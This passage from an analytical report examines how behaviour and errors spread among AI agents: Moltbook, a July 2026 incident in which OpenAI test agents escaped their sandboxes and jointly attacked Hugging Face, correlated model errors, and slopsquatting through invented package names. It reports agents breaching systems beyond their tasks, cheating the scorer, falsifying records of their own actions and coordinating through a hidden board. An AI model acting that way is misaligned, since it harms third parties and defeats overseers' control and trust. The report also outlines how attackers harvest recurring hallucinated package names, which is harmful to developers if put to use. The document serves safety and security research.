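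Li mainly uses the shutdown to check the method, since owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and Li concludes that human-directed agents returned first. But he explains a high share of regular accounts over the following days by saying that autonomous agents returned before human-directed ones. These explanations contradict each other, so the percentages are best taken as rough indications.

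His findings about Moltbook's best-known topics are more useful here. He traced six of these topics, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. On average, 91 per cent of the content on these topics appeared in new posts and 9 per cent in replies. This looks more like broadcasting than conversation, although an agent that picked up an idea from another agent could also have written a new post about it.

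#### What short conversations do not show

Li also reports that a post's characteristics fade quickly as agents reply to one another, with a half-life of 0.58 reply levels in threads started by human-influenced accounts and 0.72 in those started by autonomous accounts. A worm whose instructions faded that fast could not spread far.

But the published illustration of this fading uses word counts from only 267 threads. In the human-influenced threads, average length fell from 119 words in the post to 16 at the second level of replies. In the autonomous threads it fell from 67 to 38, which implies a half-life of about 2.4 levels, not 0.72. More importantly, the length of a reply doesn't determine whether it contains a complete instruction.

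Reply chains may also be a poor guide to how a worm would spread on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues found no chain deeper than four levels, and fewer than one comment in 1,000 reached even the second level. But a worm would not need long chains, because an infected agent could start a new post that every other agent might see at its next visit.

A more serious obstacle is that many accounts were active only briefly. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that the median time between an account's first and last visible action was under two and a half minutes. An agent that never returns cannot read an infected post on one visit and repeat it on the next. Some agents may have kept reading without posting, but the public record wouldn't show this.

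Price and colleagues could see posts, vote totals and at most 100 top-level comments on each post, but not who had voted or which accounts never posted or commented. The public data also doesn't include a log of what each agent read. Without one, researchers cannot tell how many exposed agents were not infected, so they cannot calculate an infection rate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators had far better records of this incident than anyone has of Moltbook.

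In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three took no payment from OpenAI, though it supplied the computing credits and could remove non-public information from their report.

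OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

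The agents also had the same kind of task. Each had to break into a particular test program through a particular flaw, but an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of these tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the automatic scorer worked. Any of them might have had this idea without hearing it from another agent.

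#### How the agents came to the board

Agents seem to have started exchanging messages largely because they ran on the same model and faced the same kind of problem. Earlier agents had set up a message board in June, and OpenAI reports that it erased those messages on 6 July, before the new tests began. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents in the new tests had created another board. About five hours later, a different agent, apparently unaware of that board, set up the one that became popular.

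The popular board then grew quickly, with 53 agents posting after three hours and 76 after six. Much of its later growth came when OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Activity fell early on 12 July mainly because many runs ended at the same moment. The curve of active agents therefore partly reflects OpenAI's timetable and differs from that of a simple contagion.

The agents could misread what was happening. The agent that founded the main board wrote as if many others had discovered messaging at the same time, although its own messages had prompted some of them.

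#### How they came to join the attack

The evidence for transmission is much stronger at the next step. Early on 11 July, one agent reported a first success against Hugging Face, and another repeated it and posted the details on the board. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board had taken part in the effort until then, but the share soon rose above 90 per cent. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent of them joined, some perhaps only briefly.

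Hundreds of those 533 agents changed course within hours of the report. The agents had begun work at different times, so if each had arrived at the idea alone after a certain amount of effort, they should have joined at different times too. New launches can't explain the timing because these agents were already running. They also used findings that other agents had posted, which they could only have obtained by reading the posts or repeating the work.

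Some agents wrote down why they changed course. One read about the success, called it more important than its current project and posted an alert for the others. Another admitted that the attack was outside its task but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This agent cited both its impossible task and its peers' behaviour, so its decision is hard to attribute to only one cause.

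Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
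| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The most common reasons came from the shared task, and only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Messages may have influenced more agents than that, since an agent could have wanted information about the scorer for days and learned only from the board that Hugging Face was a promising place to look. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels in detail, and the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

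Agents could also restrain one another through messages. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private data set and asked the board for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent wrote that it would not send the email. This is good evidence that agents changed their plans because of what others wrote, since the objection went against what the first agent had been considering.

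#### Copying and separate invention

Personal mailboxes on the board show how investigators can tell copying from independent invention. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long. It had apparently not seen the first mailbox. Several hours after that, a third mailbox appeared, and within about seven minutes another agent had looked at it and created its own. In its reasoning, that agent described this as using a new convention. This is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found.

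Agents also developed ways to falsify parts of the records of their own actions. At least three seem to have done this before the agent whose version became popular, but the earlier versions didn't spread widely. The popular version included ready-made code and an explanation, and dozens of agents reproduced it. Several agents could evidently invent the technique alone, but most that used it probably got it from the board.

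#### Is this contagion?

The attack spread between agents if the host is one run of an agent and the "infection" is joining the attack. Participants posted material that drew in others, without anyone outside directing them. But no attacker had planted an instruction, and many agents were already trying to cheat, so the messages did not have to turn an obedient agent into a cheating one. The board gave these agents a target and the means to attack it.

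The attack may also have spread more like a broadcast than a chain. One post could reach hundreds of agents at once, and most of the agents that joined may have recruited nobody. The clearest evidence of longer chains comes from an earlier project to deceive the scorer. One agent coordinated much of that work, and the agents it gave tasks to often passed tasks on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues chose at random, nine had at some point received an assignment that led back to this coordinator.

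Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the board, so they cannot say how many others would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. The rest of OpenAI's agents would not be a fair comparison without adjustment. Agents usually found the board because they had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat, while those that never found it probably included many with solvable tasks, which had less reason to attack anyone. Having an impossible task therefore affected both which agents were connected and how they behaved, which is the difficulty Shalizi and Thomas describe.

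### The records that would settle each case

Investigators would need to know when each agent read a message, where that message came from, and what similar agents did without it.

| Record | Moltbook | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure times | Not in the public data; the forum's server logs may show which posts each agent received | In the transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of most actions |
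| Message lineage | Public posts allow comparisons of wording, but agents' memories and their owners' instructions are missing | Wijk and colleagues could trace nearly all messages to the agents that wrote them |
| Comparable agents that saw no messages | Agents with the same model and settings that never visited the forum | Agents with the same model and task that never found the board |

Even complete server logs from Moltbook would not be enough to trace how an instruction spread, because they would show that an agent received a post but not what it did next. Investigators would also need the agent's memory from before and after the visit. If an instruction appeared in the memory only after the agent had read it on Moltbook, and the agent then reposted it without a request from its owner, that would be one hop from agent to agent. A self-sustaining outbreak would require many such hops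 and a reproduction number above one.

The forum's operators could measure influence more directly by showing a harmless, distinctive post to a random half of the agents. If its wording later appeared mainly among agents in that half, they probably got it from the post. If it appeared equally often in both halves, the agents might have produced it separately, or those that saw the post might have passed the wording on to the rest. The logs would help show which explanation is right.

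Some agents in the July incident had exactly the same task as another agent and called each other duplicates. If OpenAI still has the transcripts of duplicates that never found the board, investigators could compare how often those agents tried to attack Hugging Face with how often the duplicates that found the board did. They would have to allow for how long each agent had run, since some had much more time than others to find the board or think of the attack.

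Researchers could get cleaner evidence by starting many copies of a model on the same impossible tasks in a sealed simulation and letting only half of them read the board's messages. They can't do this with the research model, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it supplied only about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and the research model may have responded differently.

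## Correlated errors in widely used language models

In the July 2026 incident, several of OpenAI's agents separately invented the same tricks, which is unsurprising for copies of one model. But models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, even though they have different weights and exchange no messages. This common-cause failure does the most damage where people rely on several models to check one another. An attacker who can predict a shared mistake can also exploit it against the users of every model that makes it.

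### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement reveals little about shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong, using published results from two multiple-choice leaderboards.

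| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm, agreed more often than random choice would explain.

Models from the same developer agreed more often than models from different developers, by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. A shared architecture added about eight points on Hugging Face; the Helm data don't include architecture. Accuracy had a separate effect. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 more wrong answers in every 100 than two models of average accuracy did, and on Hugging Face they agreed on five more.

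Choosing models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models.

The effect of accuracy on the correlation of errors is partly a product of the tests. Very accurate models get few questions wrong, and some of those questions have the wrong answer in the key. Two perfect models would be marked wrong only on these questions, and they would always give the same answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. Six of the seven questions were faulty. But such cases are rare. All 37 models failed on 160 of the test's roughly 12,000 questions, and Bradley believes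 that the official answer is right for most of these.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which language models ranked the applicants and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a different model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for any firm, but every firm could also reject a good one, even though none had copied another. But in a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, applicants who found jobs got their first choice more often when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

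### Shared errors in forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which counts as one if the event happened and zero if it did not. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where zero means no relation and one means the errors rise and fall in exact proportion.

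The models may have seen some outcomes in their training data. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the questions as likely leaks because all three models answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78.

The correlation between two models' forecast errors overstates how much they share mistaken beliefs, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and choose their probabilities independently, scattered around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters in earlier research, but this comparison is fair only if that research measured errors in the same way.

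The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. On technology questions, the average overestimate was 25 points.

### Measurements on newer models

Spiro's three models date from 2024, and most of those Kim and colleagues examined are from 2024 or earlier. Several studies from 2026 include more recent models and still find shared errors.

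In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject items such as computer programs and mathematical solutions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities.

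| Study | What it correlates | Average between two different models |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Right and wrong answers | 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the test |
| Chen, 15 models | Right and wrong answers | 0.38 on a hard test, 0.46 on an easier mixture |
| Li and Hai, open models of different families | Estimated tendencies behind the votes | About 0.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Sizes of numerical errors | 0.64 to 0.67 with extreme values limited or removed; 0.83 without |

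The rows are not a ranking, because the studies measure different things. Li and Hai, for example, assume that each vote depends on a hidden score and estimate how strongly the scores correlate. For the same votes, this usually gives a higher figure than comparing right and wrong answers directly.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of tests. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer and subtracted the rate expected by chance, allowing for wrong options that attract many models. The average pair scored about 0.14 on a scale where zero is chance and one is the maximum. Part of this excess arises because some questions are hard for every model.

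Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. They compressed two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts into one file. If the joint file is much smaller than two separate compressed files would be in total, the models write in similar patterns. After they corrected for how often each character occurs, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. Comparing the answers' meaning did not separate the pairs this way. They have not yet tested whether a panel chosen by this method performs better.

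Some evidence points to weaker correlation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks within one group of models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two that did best. This runs against the finding that accurate models share more errors. With only 62 tasks, though, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.36.

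### What correlation does to a vote

Suppose three models each give a wrong answer to 20 per cent of questions, and a system accepts whatever the majority says. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two models are wrong is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The vote errs 10.4 per cent of the time, about half as often as one model.

Correlated errors need another calculation. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a beta-binomial model, which gives each question its own difficulty. On a question of difficulty θ, every model has probability θ of being wrong, and the models then err independently. The difficulties follow a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers. If p is the average error rate and c is the correlation between two models' errors, these are

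a = p(1 − c)/c and b = (1 − p)(1 − c)/c

With p = 0.2 and c = 0.77, a is about 0.06 and b about 0.24. These values are so small that nearly every question is either very easy or very hard for all the models. All three are wrong on 14.6 per cent of questions and exactly two are wrong on another 5.1 per cent, so the majority vote is wrong 19.7 per cent of the time. Using the vote instead of a single model prevents about one mistake in 70.

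This example uses Spiro's 0.77 as an illustration, although he measured forecasts rather than right or wrong answers. At 0.39, the highest of Kohli's averages, the vote is wrong 17.4 per cent of the time and prevents about one mistake in eight.

#### Adding more models

With independent errors, a large enough panel of models that are each right more often than not would almost never be wrong. Correlation puts a floor under the error rate. In Li and Hai's model, if each voter is right with probability p and the correlation between the hidden scores is ρ, then even an unlimited number of voters would err with probability

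Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 14 per cent.

Asking the same model again helps even less. Li and Hai ran each model three times with some randomness in its answers, and the median correlation between runs was 1.00. Taking a majority vote across the three runs made almost no difference.

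Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. A panel of k models with an average correlation r is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. Nine models at 0.391 are worth about 2.2, and no number of models at that correlation would be worth more than 2.6. By the same formula, Spiro's three forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 he gives.

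Even when all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, that answer differed from the human majority's 9 per cent of the time.

#### The vote against the best model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The table compares the accuracy of a majority vote with that of the best single model, for both this test and Kohli's.

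| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first sentence test | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second sentence test | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing between explanations | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because the best model was known only after the results were in. In Kohli's first test, the average model was right only 67.5 per cent of the time, so the vote was still better than a model picked at random. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the loss caused by correlation.

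For 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but it is hard to tell which one. Checks that don't rely on another model, such as looking up the statute or running code, can help.

#### Why the average correlation is not enough

The correlation between pairs of models doesn't fully determine how often a whole group fails. If three models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on eight, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from zero to eight questions.

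- In one case, the eight are the same for every pair. All three models fail on those eight, and each also fails alone on 12 others. The majority is wrong on eight questions.
- In another case, each pair shares a different eight. The three models never all fail together, but a majority is wrong on 24 questions, which is worse than using one model.

Both cases have a pairwise correlation of 0.25. At a correlation of 0.77, the majority's error rate could be anywhere from 16 to 24 per cent, so the beta-binomial model's 19.7 per cent is one possible value.

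Chen found that all 67 models failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics questions, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1 per cent. The observed figure is based on only 17 such questions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent, but even the lower end is above the prediction. No system that chooses among the models' answers can correctly answer a question that all of them failed.

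Multiple-choice tests can hide shared ignorance, because one model among many is likely to pick the right option by luck. When models had to write their own answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, all of them failed on the same 12.7 per cent.

### Software packages that don't exist

An attacker can exploit a shared error if it leads people to something the attacker can control. Models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that nobody has published. Anyone can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for developers to follow the advice. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*.

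#### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often language models invent software packages, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they mentioned, and open models 21.7 per cent. Together they produced 205,474 different invented names, but 81 per cent of these names each came from only one model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) summarises these results and repeats the measurement on newer models.

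Models can invent the same software package names repeatedly. When researchers gave a model the same prompt ten times, 43 per cent of the invented names appeared in every answer and 58 per cent appeared more than once, according to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026). An attacker can therefore find useful names by asking ordinary programming questions and noting which invented names recur.

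Churilov gave the original prompts to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They produced almost 200,000 answers, and between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. Open models no longer seem to stand out, though DeepSeek was the only one tested. But the best model of 2026 did no better than the best of 2024, which invented 3.59 per cent of the packages it mentioned.

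All five models invented the same 104 package names. These names are the clearest sign of correlated error here, and the most useful to an attacker, who could reach customers of four competing companies by registering just one. Churilov had earlier reported 127 such names, but removed 26 after finding that the models' code was correct. It had looked wrong because some Python packages are installed under one name and used in a program under another.

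#### Who registers the names

An attacker could query the models on Churilov's scale for about $1,160 and register packages for free. Yet few people seem to be doing this, as only about 1 per cent of the invented names were registered within six months. Churilov had accidentally left his list of names public during that time, but people registered the published names no more often than others.

At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had carried malware until the registries removed it, and someone registered another with malware after Churilov's test. The attackers may have chosen these names without consulting a model, because a name that a model would suggest may also look plausible to a hurried developer.

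Checking that a package exists before installing it fails as a defence once somebody registers the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names that small, locally run models suggest already exist in Python's registry, as low-quality packages or imitations of real ones. This is consistent with Churilov's 1 per cent, which includes only names that had no owner when the model suggested them.

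A company can protect itself more reliably by letting its agents install only packages it has approved. Someone with good intentions can also protect everyone by registering a package name once, because an attacker can then no longer take it. This works without retraining any model.

#### From one invention to 237 repositories

On 14 January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered an npm package called react-codeshift. Nobody had published a package under that name before, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to run it. The name combines two real package names, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces all the references to one addition to one repository in October 2025. The addition contained 47 agent skills that a language model had written and that apparently nobody had reviewed.

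People then copied the repository. About 100 copies kept the file in its original place, one user put it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. (DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* says that the name spread after Eriksen registered it, but by his own account the copies were already there.)

A single invention was enough to put this name in hundreds of repositories, so the number of repositories does not measure how often models invented it. This differs from the 104 names that five models produced separately, although in both cases the same text appeared in many places.

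Nearly all the copies of the skill came directly from the original, much as the Broad Street cholera cases came from one well, and most were never copied themselves. Developers made the copies, and agents that read the skill had no instruction to pass it on, so this wasn't a self-spreading outbreak either.

After Eriksen registered the name, the package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from automated scanners and services that mirror the registry. Over the next five days it had one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skill, because downloads of a package nobody wants normally drop to zero. If he is right, an attacker would have gained a few victims a day.

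In an earlier case, the researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty, harmless package as huggingface-cli, a Python package name that models had invented. It had over 30,000 downloads in three months, DZone reports. Alibaba had copied the wrong installation command into the public instructions for one of its projects.

In July 2026 a group including Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton, who had worked on the Morris-II email worm, disclosed a more systematic version called HalluSquatting. Callahan reported in Forkast that the researchers found coding assistants invent package names predictably enough for attackers to register malicious packages under those names in advance.

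All of this is parallel exploitation of a common-cause failure. The attacker publishes one package and each model independently directs its users to it, so the attack doesn't need to spread from one victim to another. If the package contained a worm like Shai-Hulud, the worm could then spread through stolen publishing credentials, without relying on the models' mistake.

### Do people pick up errors from models?

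An error could also spread if people adopted it from a model and passed it on. Spiro tested the adoption step on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He compared the community's forecast before November with its forecast from February 2023 onwards to see whether it had moved towards what the three language models would later predict.

People's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts tend to improve as news arrives, and the models were often right, so people could have moved in the same direction without consulting them. Spiro therefore included the true outcome in the calculation. People then moved only about 2.3 per cent of the way towards the models' forecasts, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

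The test was too weak to show whether there is any pull. If the true pull were 2.3 per cent, a study of this size would detect it only 23 per cent of the time. The results are compatible with no pull and with a pull of up to 7 per cent. Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

A larger sample would not solve two other problems. None of the three models existed in February 2023, so forecasters who used ChatGPT then saw an older model's predictions. Metaculus forecasters also have little reason to defer to a model, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any model in the study. People with less experience might be easier to influence.

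Spiro also compared the errors by subject. Before ChatGPT, people had tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models did later, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. He suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. This shared source would explain why separately built models err in the same direction. However, five subjects is a very small sample, and the correlation just misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

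The huggingface-cli case is better evidence that a person can pass on a model's mistake. The name went from a model into Alibaba's instructions, where other people and any agent searching the web for help could read it. But this is a single case, and somebody at Alibaba could have prevented it by testing the command.

### Models trained on other models' outputs

Developers often train one model on text generated by another because this is cheaper than collecting human examples. The new model can pick up the other's weaknesses along with its skills, as the digit classifiers trained by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did.

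Removing everything objectionable from a teacher model's text may not stop a student model trained on it from picking up the teacher's flaws. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than it had before the training. Harmful tendencies could pass to a student in the same way.

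The preference generally did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. The numbers apparently reflect small changes in the teacher's weights, rather than a message about owls that any model could learn. Training on them pushes a student with nearly the same weights in the same direction.

Subliminal learning is therefore a poor explanation for the errors that GPT, Claude and Gemini share, since different companies built them from different bases. It is more relevant to successive versions of one company's model, or to the many models derived from a single open one. Any model, whatever its base, can learn ordinary mistakes from readable text, such as a false statement or an invented package name.

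#### Inheriting an error and passing it on

In these experiments, a student model inherits a trait once. For an error to spread by itself, the student would also have to pass it on to other models, and to enough of them to replace those that developers correct or retire.

Suppose that 100 models train on the outputs of one popular teacher, and half of them inherit a flaw. If two in every 100 models later become teachers with ten students each, the 50 flawed models produce one flawed teacher on average, and five of its students inherit the flaw. Those five lead to an average of 0.5 more flawed models. The reproduction number after the first generation is therefore 0.1, and nearly all the damage comes directly from the original teacher.

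A few influential models could therefore spread a flaw widely even if their students never pass it on. As with any common source, the developers of those models are in the best position to stop the spread. But removing the flaw from a teacher does not remove it from students that already have it.

The number would be higher if most models were routinely used to train others. When a company trains each new version on the previous one's outputs, each model has only one successor, so a flaw can persist but not multiply.

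Somebody also has to gather the text and train a model at each step, which usually takes weeks or months. Developers have that long to find an error before it reaches the next generation, though they can miss one that their tests don't cover, especially if they use the teacher to check the student's answers.
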